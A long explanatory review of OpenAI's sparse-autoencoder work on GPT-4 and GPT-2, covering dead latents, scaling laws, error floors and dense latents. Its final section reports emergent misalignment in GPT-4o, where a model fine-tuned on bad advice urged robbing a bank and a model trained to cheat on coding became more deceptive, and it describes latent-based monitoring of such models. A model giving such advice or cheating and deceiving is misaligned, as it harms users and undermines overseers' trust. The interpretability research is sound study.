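Simon and colleagues instead recommend starting b_pre at the centre of the data. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, ordinary training left about 75 per cent of latents dead, AuxK left about 25 per cent, and centring left almost none. Centring also improved the surviving latents, with a centred dictionary of 2,048 latents capturing 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred dictionary of 8,192.

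OpenAI's recipe already included centring. Gao and colleagues start b_pre at the geometric median of a sample of activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The failures on protein models occurred when AuxK was used without centring, so they probably don't explain the latents that stayed dead on GPT-4.

Centring is not enough when the activations vary along only a few directions, because most randomly chosen latents then have little to respond to. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found this problem in the outputs of attention steps, whose effective dimension is about 60 per cent of their full width. They projected the random decoder directions onto the directions in which the activations vary most, then copied them to the encoder as in tied initialisation. Combined with SparseAdam, a variant of the Adam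 optimiser for sparse gradients, this cut dead latents from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent in a million-latent dictionary for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. The residual stream, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, has an effective dimension of around 90 per cent of its full width, so this problem should be milder there.

Extreme sparsity remains difficult even with AuxK. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that dictionaries with a low k took much longer to clear their dead latents, especially when n was large. This fits the k/n argument, since revived latents compete for fewer places. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features, found that at an L0 of 15, some newer designs had many latents that counted as dead but still activated occasionally, far less than once per window. Counts of dead latents therefore depend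 partly on the length of the window. The paper suggests that training may have settled into a poor solution in these cases.

A dead latent may also be one that the dictionary doesn't need. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, suggests this for networks trained on a toy reinforcement-learning problem, where live latents past a certain number may be unhelpful. This is less likely to explain OpenAI's 90 per cent dead latents, because they came with a substantially higher error.

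### Splitting the dictionary across GPUs

An autoencoder with 16 million latents would have about 25 billion weights in its encoder and decoder even if GPT-4's activation vectors were only as long as GPT-2 small's. It is too large to train on a single GPU, and Gao and colleagues say that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

The researchers split the latents into 512 shards of about 32,000 each. Each GPU can find the largest values in its own shard, but finding the k largest overall requires comparing values across shards. The GPUs therefore share their candidates through an all-gather, which gives each GPU the data from all the others, and then apply the same global cutoff. To reduce the traffic, the researchers limited each shard to a capacity factor of 2, which normally means twice its even share. If too many of the top latents are in one shard,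 this limit could exclude some of them.

Other common ways of dividing up a large model were no use here. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs, but an autoencoder has only two layers. Having so few layers also leaves little computation to do while data travels between GPUs.

Gao and colleagues avoided most of the computation by writing GPU routines, called kernels, that skip latents whose value is zero. Ordinary training of this network would take six large matrix multiplications per step, two to produce the latent values and the reconstruction, and four to produce gradients for the decoder weights, the latent values, the encoder weights and b_pre. The encoder still has to compute all n outputs to find the k largest, but most of the remaining work involves only the active latents. For b_pre, they sum the gradients over the batch before multiplying by the encoder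 weights, which replaces a large multiplication with a small one.

As the fraction of active latents approaches zero, the encoder's forward multiplication becomes the only step that still takes much compute, which in theory reduces total compute sixfold. In practice, that multiplication took up much of the computing time, and its outputs took up much of the memory. With the usual batch size, 16 million latents produce about 2 trillion encoder outputs per step. The researchers hoped to reduce this compute and memory use with mixture-of-experts designs, which would run only part of the encoder on each token.

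### Large batches and small gradients

Most experiments used batches of 131,072 tokens, while earlier work typically used 2,048 or 4,096. Large batches give many GPUs enough work to justify the communication between them. On GPT-2 small, batch size did not strongly affect the error of fully trained dictionaries, provided the other settings were right.

But large batches also make some gradients tiny. In a 2-million-latent dictionary with k = 32, the average latent is active on only about two of the 131,072 tokens in a batch, and averaging over the batch divides its gradient by 131,072. This interferes with Adam, the optimiser that Gao and colleagues used. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant ε, so the scale of the loss normally doesn't affect the size of the update. If the typical gradient is 10⁻⁹, the common default ε of 10⁻⁸ makes the update 11 times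 too small. With the ε of 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ that the researchers used in many experiments, it would be only 1.6 times too small. They used even lower values for some of the largest runs.

The GPT-4 dictionaries also needed gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient. Without it, training at higher learning rates was unstable and could diverge. Dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small did not need clipping. In every experiment, Gao and colleagues also kept a moving average of the weights with a coefficient of 0.999, which covers roughly the last thousand steps. Averaging made training slightly more tolerant of high learning rates. They tuned the learning rate on small dictionaries and extrapolated the trend to large ones. By the time they launched the 16-million-latent run, they had worked out how to scale all the relevant settings and were "decently confident" that it would work.

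### The GPT-4 run

The researchers trained the largest dictionary on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, or about 305,000 steps at the usual batch size. Before training, as well as when measuring the error, they centred each vector by subtracting the average of its own entries, and they scaled it. This centring is separate from b_pre, which represents the centre of the whole dataset. They prepared the vectors from GPT-2 small in the same way, using layer 8 after early dictionaries for the last layer had looked worse. Scaling matters most for the first token of a sequence, whose vector in most layers of GPT-2 small is more than ten times as long as the others.

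The training sequences were only 64 tokens long, about a short paragraph, so the dictionary could not learn from behaviour that depends on a long document or an extended conversation. The short context may also make the reconstruction error look lower than it would be in normal use. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, possibly because the residual stream holds more features by then. They did not test how far this trend continues beyond 64 tokens.

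The paper does not state k for this run. The public repository, OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024), has weights only for GPT-2 small, so outsiders cannot check the 7 per cent figure.

The researchers also ran out of compute before the 16-million-latent dictionary converged. With more training, its error would presumably have fallen further and some of the remaining dead latents might have revived, since the number of dead latents on GPT-2 small generally kept falling during training. Because the run stopped early, Gao and colleagues could not include this dictionary among the fully trained ones they used to measure how error falls with size.

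## Scaling laws for latents, sparsity, tokens and compute

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's error from its size, its training data or the compute spent on it. Gao and colleagues fitted two kinds of scaling law to their dictionaries. L(C) is the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute, C, if the experimenter may pick any dictionary size and stop training at any point. L(N) is the lowest error achievable with a given number of latents, N (also written n), if training continues until the error stops falling.

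### The best error for a compute budget

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had studied L(C) for dictionaries in April 2024, borrowing the approach from work on language models. With a fixed budget, a very small dictionary soon stops improving and a very large one barely gets started, so the best size lies in between. OpenAI's fit for GPT-4 is

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084

L is the normalised MSE, and C is the compute used for the dictionary as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The smallest dictionaries do not follow the trend.

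Only the second term falls as compute grows, and halving it takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times as much compute. According to the formula, a dictionary trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute would have an error of about 0.19, and more compute could reduce only 0.10 of that. Halving that 0.10 would take almost four times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Gao and colleagues called this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. People use a language model for its predictions, so it makes sense to choose the size that predicts best for a given amount of compute. They use an autoencoder for its latents, and the reconstruction is only a means of getting them. A larger dictionary also reaches a low error more easily, because it allows more combinations of latents. Specifying which 32 of 131,072 latents are active takes about 430 bits, while specifying 32 of 16.8 million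 takes about 650. Some of the larger dictionary's advantage comes from this extra capacity, whether or not its latents mean anything.

L(N) avoids using the error to choose the dictionary size, but comparing errors across different sizes still isn't fair. Reaching L(N) also takes a lot of compute, and the researchers said that in practice they would train for a number of tokens between those used for L(C) and L(N).

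### The joint law for latents and sparsity

For dictionaries trained to convergence on GPT-4, one formula covers both the number of latents and the number active on each token:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The formula looks simpler for a fixed k. At k = 32 it becomes

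L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.20

The first term is a power law that shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, called the irreducible term or floor, doesn't depend on n. With 131,072 latents, the first term is 0.22 and the total is about 0.42. With 16.8 million, they are 0.10 and about 0.30, so the floor makes up two thirds of the remaining error.

The table repeats the calculation for two other values of k. All its errors are calculated from the fit rather than measured. The right-hand column is also an extrapolation, because the fit excludes the unconverged 16-million-latent run.

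| k | Exponent of n | Floor | Error at n = 131,072 | Error at n = 16.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.133 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 32 | −0.163 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 128 | −0.221 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The exponent of n is β_n + γ ln k. Because γ is negative, the curve gets steeper as k increases, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. Halving the first term takes about 180 times as many latents at k = 16, but about 23 times at k = 128. This is plausibly because a latent for a minor pattern can lower the error only on tokens where it ranks in the top k, and at k = 16 stronger patterns usually outrank it.

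Activating more latents lowers the error in any dictionary with more than about 490 latents, because the negative γ then outweighs the positive β_k. The floor also falls as k rises, because η is negative, but only by about 16 per cent for an eightfold increase in k.

In the table, raising k from 16 to 128 lowers the error about as much as multiplying the number of latents by 128. Raising k takes much less compute, but it gives a person eight times as many active latents to interpret on every token.

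### Tokens, learning rates and larger language models

Larger dictionaries need more training tokens to converge, but the number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of latents, n. Gao and colleagues found that it rises roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. The fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the researchers tried only a coarse set of learning rates and the learning rate affects how many tokens a run needs. With an exponent of 0.65, a dictionary 128 times as large needs about 23 times as many tokens. Compute per token is roughly proportional to n, so the run takes about 3,000 times as much compute.

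This trend has to break at some point. Each token still activates only k latents, so in the same example the average latent gets less than a fifth as many activations to learn from, and that number would approach zero if n kept growing. The number of tokens must eventually grow about as fast as n. The researchers note that the exponent could stay very slightly below 1, because a TopK autoencoder with infinitely many latents and their initial weights would need no training, since every possible input would already have some random direction pointing at it. The researchers doubt that this matters at realistic sizes.

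The learning rate has to fall as the dictionary grows. The largest rate at which training converges is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, so quadrupling the latents halves it. The best rate for L(N) is also about four times lower than the best rate for L(C). Batch size and gradient clipping had little effect on the converged error but substantially affected L(C). L(C) therefore depends more on optimiser details than L(N) does, and another team's L(C) curve could differ from OpenAI's for reasons unrelated to GPT-4.

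A token count combines new and repeated data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) uses separate variables for the number of unique activations and the total number used in training, including repeats. It adapts a formula from language-model research in which repeated examples bring diminishing returns. The distinction should matter most for rare patterns, because a pattern that occurs once in the data is still a single example after eight passes.

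Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the subject model, the language model whose activations the autoencoder is trained on. At k = 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their errors fell more slowly as latents were added. An autoencoder with enough latents for one model will therefore have too few for a larger one, and the difference in the number needed grows as the target error gets lower. Holding k at 32 may exaggerate this effect, because if a larger model has more features present on each token, 32 latents cover a smaller share of them.

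### Dense solutions when k is close to the width

The joint law holds only when k is small compared with d_model, the width of the activation vector. For example, a dictionary for GPT-2 small could have two latents for each of 768 perpendicular directions, one pointing each way, because latents can't be negative. At most one latent in each pair would be active on a token, so k = 768 would be enough to reconstruct every vector perfectly, but the GPT-4 law would still predict a floor of 0.15 at that k. The dictionary would be useless, though, because it would only rewrite the vector in different coordinates.

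Training can approach this kind of solution well before k reaches d_model. The top k principal components, the directions that explain the most variance, give a good reconstruction if they are active on nearly every token. As k grows, this becomes competitive with using each latent rarely. Gao and colleagues tested for it by averaging how often the 768 most frequently active latents in each GPT-2 small dictionary activate. Dense solutions began to appear around k = 256 and were clear at k = 512.

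The scaling trends broke down at about the same point. The curve of error against k bent, and at k = 512 the error depended much less on the number of latents. The researchers also had the impression that the latents became noticeably less interpretable. In the most extreme case, with k = 512 and 2,048 latents, a quarter of the latents are active on every token.

Researchers cannot keep lowering the error by raising k, even though the table above makes doing so look worthwhile. The GPT-2 results suggest keeping k below about a third of the width, but that limit comes from one small model and a few values of k.

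### A replication on text embeddings

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found similar power laws for TopK autoencoders trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text for purposes such as search. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to embed the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers.

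For a fixed k, the normalised error fell as n^−0.12 to n^−0.18, and fell faster at higher k. The values of k ranged from 16 to 128. Over that range, the GPT-4 law gives exponents from −0.13 to −0.22. Error also fell as a power of compute, with exponents from −0.11 at k = 16 to −0.16 at k = 64. The fits explained more than 93 per cent of the variation.

This supports the general form of OpenAI's law, including the sign of γ, but it does not test the floor, because O'Neill and colleagues fitted their curves without one. Their dictionaries had between two and nine times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions. Over that range, less than a factor of five, a power law with a floor looks almost the same as a slightly shallower one without a floor. For the same reason, the close match between the exponents is only limited evidence that their true values agree.

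### The irreducible term

Scaling laws for language models are expected to include an irreducible loss term, because even a perfect model cannot predict text with certainty. Gao and colleagues expected no such term for autoencoders, since an infinitely large dictionary would have no error, but including one substantially improved their fits for both L(C) and L(N).

As compute grows without limit, L(C) should approach the floor of a fully trained dictionary, but the two fits give different values for that floor. L(C) gives 0.09, while the joint law gives 0.20 at k = 32 and would give 0.09 only at a k of about 360,000, far outside the range in which it holds. Both values are extrapolated well beyond the dictionaries that OpenAI trained, so neither is a dependable estimate of the error that would remain.

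#### Noise

OpenAI hypothesizes that activations contain a spectrum of components, some more structured than others, and that less structured components have shallower scaling curves. To examine the extreme case, the researchers trained autoencoders with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries. The error fell as n^−0.04, where n is the number of latents. On real GPT-2 small activations, which have the same number of entries, it fell as about n^−0.26. At these rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for the GPT-2 small activations and about 34 million times as many for the Gaussian vectors.

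A mixture of the two would look like a curve with a floor. Suppose 80 per cent of the error is structured and scales with an exponent of −0.26, while the other 20 per cent is noise and scales with an exponent of −0.04. After a thousandfold increase in latents, the structured part falls from 0.80 to 0.13 and the noise from 0.20 to 0.15. After another thousandfold increase, they are at 0.02 and 0.12. The total is still falling, but so slowly that a fit would treat most of the remaining error as constant. This would also resolve the conflict with the argument about infinitely many latents, because the apparent floor would be a very shallow slope.

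The experiment shows that noise could produce the bend, but it does not show that GPT-4's activations contain much noise. Gao and colleagues said they did not fully understand the term.

#### Predictable errors

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction errors of public sparse autoencoders for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B. For each autoencoder, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector, x − x̂, from the activation x. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and about half in typical cases. One might expect it to predict poorly if the errors were an unsystematic mixture of whatever rare features the autoencoder lacked. Engels et al. infer that there are large linear subspaces that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn.

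This analysis divides the error into a part that is linear in x and a remainder, called nonlinear error. At a fixed L0 in the middle layers, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude of width. In other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure. Larger dictionaries also had their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

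The nonlinear part of the error seems to contain fewer features that a bigger dictionary could learn. When the researchers trained separate autoencoders on the two parts, the one for nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for linear error. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. Both differences are in the expected direction but modest.

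Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder, which has to choose its latents in a single step, with a slower search over the same decoder directions. Total error fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, which suggests that the encoder's single-step choice explains little of it. Latents from earlier parts of the network did somewhat better, predicting between 4 and 14 per cent of the nonlinear error.

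The results from Engels and colleagues fit OpenAI's picture of components with different amounts of structure. They suggest trying a small non-sparse channel beside the dictionary, which could capture any missing activity that is dense but linear far more efficiently than millions of extra latents. It would not help with nonlinear error. Their fits also imply that some linear error would remain in even very large dictionaries, so the floor probably has more than one cause. All of this assumes that the trends continue beyond the sizes they examined, and none of their data came from GPT-4.

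#### Feature manifolds

Some features may be continuous and multi-dimensional rather than single directions. Time of day, for instance, would naturally lie on a circle, with 11 p.m. next to midnight. Researchers call such a feature a feature manifold. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how feature manifolds could affect scaling.

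Their model starts with ordinary features that are either present or absent. The i-th most common has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), where this α is unrelated to the constant in OpenAI's law. Each feature needs one latent, so the best dictionary of N latents covers the N most common features. The remaining error comes from the rarer features, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to N^−α. The error therefore follows a power law in N, and in this case a falling error does mean that the dictionary is finding new features.

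An autoencoder can use many latents on one manifold. It can cover a circle with four latents, or with 24 that are each active on a smaller arc, which lowers the loss slightly. Suppose the loss on each manifold falls as m^−β, where m is the number of latents on that manifold. The best dictionary then divides its latents so that adding one to any manifold would reduce the total loss by the same amount. If β is larger than α, the number of features covered still grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common manifold gets a fixed share of the latents at any dictionary size, and the number of features covered grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a thousand times as many latents cover only about 126 times as many features.

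In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues included a single manifold among ordinary features. A dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents represented the manifold. The error falls as a smooth power law whether or not a manifold takes up most of the latents, so we cannot tell from a clean scaling curve like OpenAI's whether this has happened. A β of 0.05 is also almost as shallow as the exponent for Gaussian noise, so manifolds could presumably produce an apparent floor too.

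Whether this happens in language models depends on α and β, which are both unknown. In two public dictionaries for Gemma 2, latent frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. Michaud and colleagues suggest that α might therefore be about 0.5 to 0.7. But the corresponding exponent in their model is −(1+α), which would make α negative, so this estimate is doubtful. To estimate β, they trained autoencoders on artificial manifolds. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05 and could absorb at least 10,000 latents.

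The result changed when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be present more or less strongly. The autoencoders then stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. The paper calls this setup more realistic and probably the strongest argument against the worrying case. It also reports few near-duplicate decoder directions in the Gemma 2 dictionaries, whereas densely covered manifolds should produce many. Still, the paper leaves the question open, and its experiments used only ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, so they don't show how TopK behaves on these shapes.

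#### Differences between layers

OpenAI fitted its joint law at only one point in the network. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) examines whether the law varies systematically between layers, and according to its subtitle, "manifold structure predicts" the differences. Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small also suggest that the law's constants would differ between layers. Reconstruction error in the residual stream rose with depth until near the end of the network, and earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge. The 0.20 floor therefore applies at best to one location in GPT-4.

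*The Geometric Wall* describes the floor as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given L0. This is reasonable for dictionaries of the sizes anyone can train, but too strong if it means dictionaries of any size, for the reason that first puzzled OpenAI.

### Billions or trillions of features

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may require "billions or trillions of features", but gave no calculation. At k = 32, the joint scaling law predicts an error of about 0.30 for 16.8 million latents, 0.25 for a billion and 0.22 for a trillion. A trillion latents would therefore remove most of the error that depends on the number of latents, which makes the estimate plausible by that measure. But the law doesn't give a number of latents at which the map would be complete, and an error of about 0.20 would remain however many were added.

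If the number of tokens needed kept growing as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, a dictionary with a billion latents would need about 14 times as many tokens as one with 16.8 million, and about 850 times the compute. A trillion latents would need about 1,300 times as many tokens and 76 million times the compute. Since 40 billion tokens were not enough for the 16-million-latent dictionary, a trillion latents would take more than 50 trillion tokens.

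OpenAI's recipe would also have to change. With a billion latents and k = 32, the average latent would activate once in 31 million tokens, so it would usually count as dead under AuxK's 10-million-token window. Developers could lengthen the window, but each latent would still activate on very few examples.

The number of latents is also a poor guide to the number of concepts. Anthropic found that its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet learned concepts roughly in order of how often they occur in the data, which suggests that larger dictionaries reach rarer concepts. But larger dictionaries also split patterns that smaller ones represent with a single latent, and if Michaud and colleagues' worrying case occurs in practice, most new latents would go to features the dictionary already covers. OpenAI's figure is best read as a guess that 16 million latents is too few by a factor of a hundred or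 more. The fitted error is still falling at that size, which is fairly good evidence that 16 million is too few, but there is little evidence for the factor.

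## What the GPT-4 and GPT-2 dictionaries contain and how they were used

OpenAI published only a viewer for its 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary. The viewer is a website where anyone can look up latents and read passages that activate them. OpenAI released the GPT-2 small dictionaries themselves, along with the training code, under the MIT licence.

### What outsiders can check

The GPT-2 small dictionaries come in two sizes, 32,768 and 131,072 latents. OpenAI's loading code lists five locations in each layer: the neurons inside the MLP, the outputs of the attention step and the MLP, and the residual stream after each of those two steps. Anyone can run a dictionary on their own text, measure its error, or switch off a latent and see how GPT-2's predictions change. The error computed in the repository's example is generally lower than the paper's normalised MSE, because the example divides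 the squared error by the squared length of the activation vector.

Other developers have made these dictionaries easier to use. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, hosts copies that load with a few lines of code in SAELens, a Python library for sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* page lets visitors browse both sizes and search for the latents that a given text activates. Neuronpedia's *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* entry, which covers one of the larger dictionaries, lists a 64-token context, so long documents exceed the context length used in training.

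The GPT-4 viewer allows much less. A reader can judge whether the passages for a latent have a common theme, but can't enter a new sentence to see whether the latent stays off when it should, change the latent's value, or measure the reconstruction error. An outsider would need GPT-4's activations as well as the dictionary's weights to do these things. Claims about what the GPT-4 dictionary contains therefore rest on OpenAI's measurements and the passages it chose to show.

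### Examples of latents

One of the GPT-4 latents in OpenAI's announcement activates on "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". The passages that activate it include a parent's reassurance that everyone has bad days, a programmer's remark that every system has warts, and a sermon on the corruption of churches. But another passage praises the perfection of human vision, so the latent may respond to perfection as much as to flaws. OpenAI also highlighted GPT-4 latents that activate on price increases and on the logs of machine-learning training runs.

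Gao and colleagues tended to find more complex latents in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. Some activate on the same concept in several languages, and others on technical concepts such as algebraic rings. The researchers came across these examples during the project, and many other latents have no clear pattern.

The most interesting examples in GPT-2 small also have a recognisable effect on the next token. One latent activates when a token breaks a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "red blue green white" and later "red blue brown". The latent activates on "brown" and makes "white" more likely as the next word, as if the old sequence were resuming. It also makes another break more likely when "red blue" next appears. A model needs to remember the earlier sequence to do this, so a list of the words that activate the latent would leave out most of what it does.

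Another latent activates inside quotation marks, especially when one quotation is nested within another. It raises the probability of a closing mark, including tokens that close both quotations at once. A third helps copy capitalised phrases. When the first word of a two-word name reappears, the latent makes the second word more likely. Gao and colleagues thought these latents might belong to interesting circuits, the networks of components that carry out a particular task, but they did not trace any.

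### Attribution and clamping

Browsing is a slow way to find a latent for a particular behaviour. Gao and colleagues instead wrote a prompt and chose some next tokens that would show the behaviour and some that would not. They took the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two groups and calculated its gradient with respect to each latent. Then they ranked the latents by

z_i × ∂(logit difference)/∂z_i

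where z_i is the value of latent i. This is attribution, an estimate of how much the latent contributed to the difference. If a latent has a value of 4 and a gradient of 0.5, it scores 2, which means that setting it to zero should lower the difference by about 2. A latent with a larger gradient but a value of zero scores nothing, because it played no part on that prompt.

On a GPT-2 dictionary with 131,072 latents and k = 32, this quickly led to latents for profanity, child sexual content, and other safety-relevant topics. The researchers then clamped some of these latents, holding each at a chosen value regardless of what the encoder computed. Clamping the profanity latent to negative values made GPT-2 produce significantly less profanity. This is a stronger intervention than switching the latent off, because a negative value, which a latent never takes in normal use, pushes the activation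 the opposite way along the latent's decoder direction.

The model still produced some profanity when copying from its prompt, presumably because copying uses information that this latent does not carry. The test shows that the latent can affect the behaviour, but Gao and colleagues reported no rates, so the test is little evidence of how reliable such control would be.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

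A few latents are active far too often to represent rare concepts. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active latents in dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, trained with different sizes and settings, and kept finding the same ones:

| What the latent tracks | Share of tokens on which it is active |
|---|---|
| Later positions in the context | about 40% |
| Earlier positions, except the first | about 35% |
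| The first token | about 30% |
| Repetitive text | about 20% |

Together, these latents take up about 1.25 of the k places on an average token. The researchers thought the two position latents would be active even more often without TopK, which probably excluded their lower values.

The first-token latent usually has a value between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token and much smaller values elsewhere. The researchers found no interpretable pattern in the smaller values and suspected interference from other directions. Similarly, the repetition latent has its highest values on lists of dates, chapter numbers, chess notation and similar text, but a random sample of its activations looks unrelated to repetition.

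Both latents always seemed to have an opposite, another latent whose decoder direction pointed almost exactly the other way. The less active member of each pair looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues guessed that the pairs were a failure of optimisation, with one latent cancelling false activations of the other. If the repetition latent had a value of 3 on an ordinary token where it should be 0, its opposite could cancel the error by also taking the value 3, but the pair would then use two of the k latents that can be active on that token.

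Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, defended dense latents, which they defined as those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They worked mainly with Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. In their main experiment, they removed the subspace spanned by a dictionary's dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new dictionary did have dense latents. They also found that longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

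Dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations. This doesn't fully settle OpenAI's guess, which was about the less active latent in each pair. That latent might have its own meaning or might only cancel the other's errors, and removing the repetition direction from GPT-2 would eliminate both latents in either case.

Sun and colleagues explain the pairs differently. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. They found such pairs in GPT-2 and Gemma, and in both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens had a partner whose encoder and decoder directions were almost exactly opposite to their own.

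Both latents in some pairs do seem to have a use. Steering Gemma towards either latent in one pair changed the topic of its continuation, but the topics depended on the text. In one passage the two latents seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another they tracked healthcare and a press conference. For 11 such pairs, an automated judge failed to match 2 to 5 per cent of the continuations to either latent when it saw examples from the same passage, and 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other passages. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction may track whichever idea is currently active. Such a latent would be useful to the model but would have no single meaning to use as a label.

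Other dense latents are easier to describe. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document, much like OpenAI's position latents. One in a late layer is active on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most are words beginning with "r". Another pair tracks how uncertain the model's next-token predictions are, and removing the pair makes them more certain.

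So discarding a latent just because it is active often would be a mistake. But nobody has shown that the uninterpretable opposites in OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries carry a signal of their own, and the original guess may still be right for some of them.

### Two subspaces of the residual stream

Gao and colleagues also looked for groups of features that occupy separate subspaces. If such groups existed, some reordering of the latents and rotation of the coordinates would split the encoder matrix into blocks, with each latent depending only on the coordinates in its own block. To look for these blocks, they decomposed the matrix into its main directions and sorted the latents by how similarly they project onto those directions.

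The latents fell into two groups with a fuzzy boundary. About 25 per cent of them read mostly from a subspace with 25 per cent of the dimensions, and the rest read mostly from the remaining dimensions. In GPT-2 small, these subspaces have about 192 and 576 dimensions.

Latents in the smaller group tend to activate on a narrow set of tokens. The researchers measured this with an effective number of tokens,

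m = exp(−Σ_v p_v ln p_v)

where p_v is the share of the latent's average squared activation that belongs to vocabulary token v. A latent that responds equally to 50 different tokens has m = 50. In the smaller group m was always below 100, while some latents in the larger group reached 1,000. One possible reading is that the smaller subspace mostly holds the identity of the current token, and the larger one holds information that depends more on context.

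The split may look cleaner than it is because latents in the smaller group also have longer encoder vectors. The researchers acknowledged that this difference can itself guide the decomposition towards separating the groups.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it hoped its latents would be useful for monitoring and steering language models, and that it planned to test this on its frontier models. A year later, it published a test of this kind on the newer GPT-4o.

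Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) started from this surprising result and showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. After training on incorrect car advice, for example, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

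Reasoning models sometimes reveal what has changed by mentioning a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought. But OpenAI pointed out in its public summary that models like GPT-4o don't write chains of thought, and that these may not stay informative in future models. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder.

The GPT-4o dictionary was trained on the middle layer of the base model, which had not yet been trained for chat. It used TopK with k = 64 and the AuxK settings from 2024. It had 2.1 million latents, an eighth as many as the GPT-4 dictionary, but was trained on 136 billion tokens, over three times as many as the GPT-4 dictionary, in sequences of 1,024 tokens instead of 64.

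The researchers gave the same 44 test prompts to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, ran the dictionary on the resulting activations, and ranked the latents by how much their average value had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents, adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation at every token. For the 40 latents with the strongest effect, they adjusted the multiple so that no more than 10 per cent of the responses became incoherent. From these, they selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

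The most powerful of the ten latents activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text, and on prompts that tell a chatbot to adopt an unscrupulous character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o probably learns many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. These characters also misbehave in other ways, so the misalignment spreads beyond bad advice.

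The latent could also reveal a problem before the misalignment test did. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training examples, its activation rose substantially with only 5 per cent incorrect data, although the misalignment score was still 0 per cent. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent incorrect data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which again scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test but had become more deceptive on other tests.

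These results are the best support for OpenAI's hope of using latents to monitor models, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers already knew what behaviour to look for and had prompts that brought it out. The fine-tuning was short, so a dictionary trained on the base model still fitted the altered one. The toxic persona latent separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones perfectly, but the researchers had selected it using many of the same models. It was not very active in models that became slightly incoherent and misaligned after training on human-written data, so it doesn't detect every kind of misalignment.

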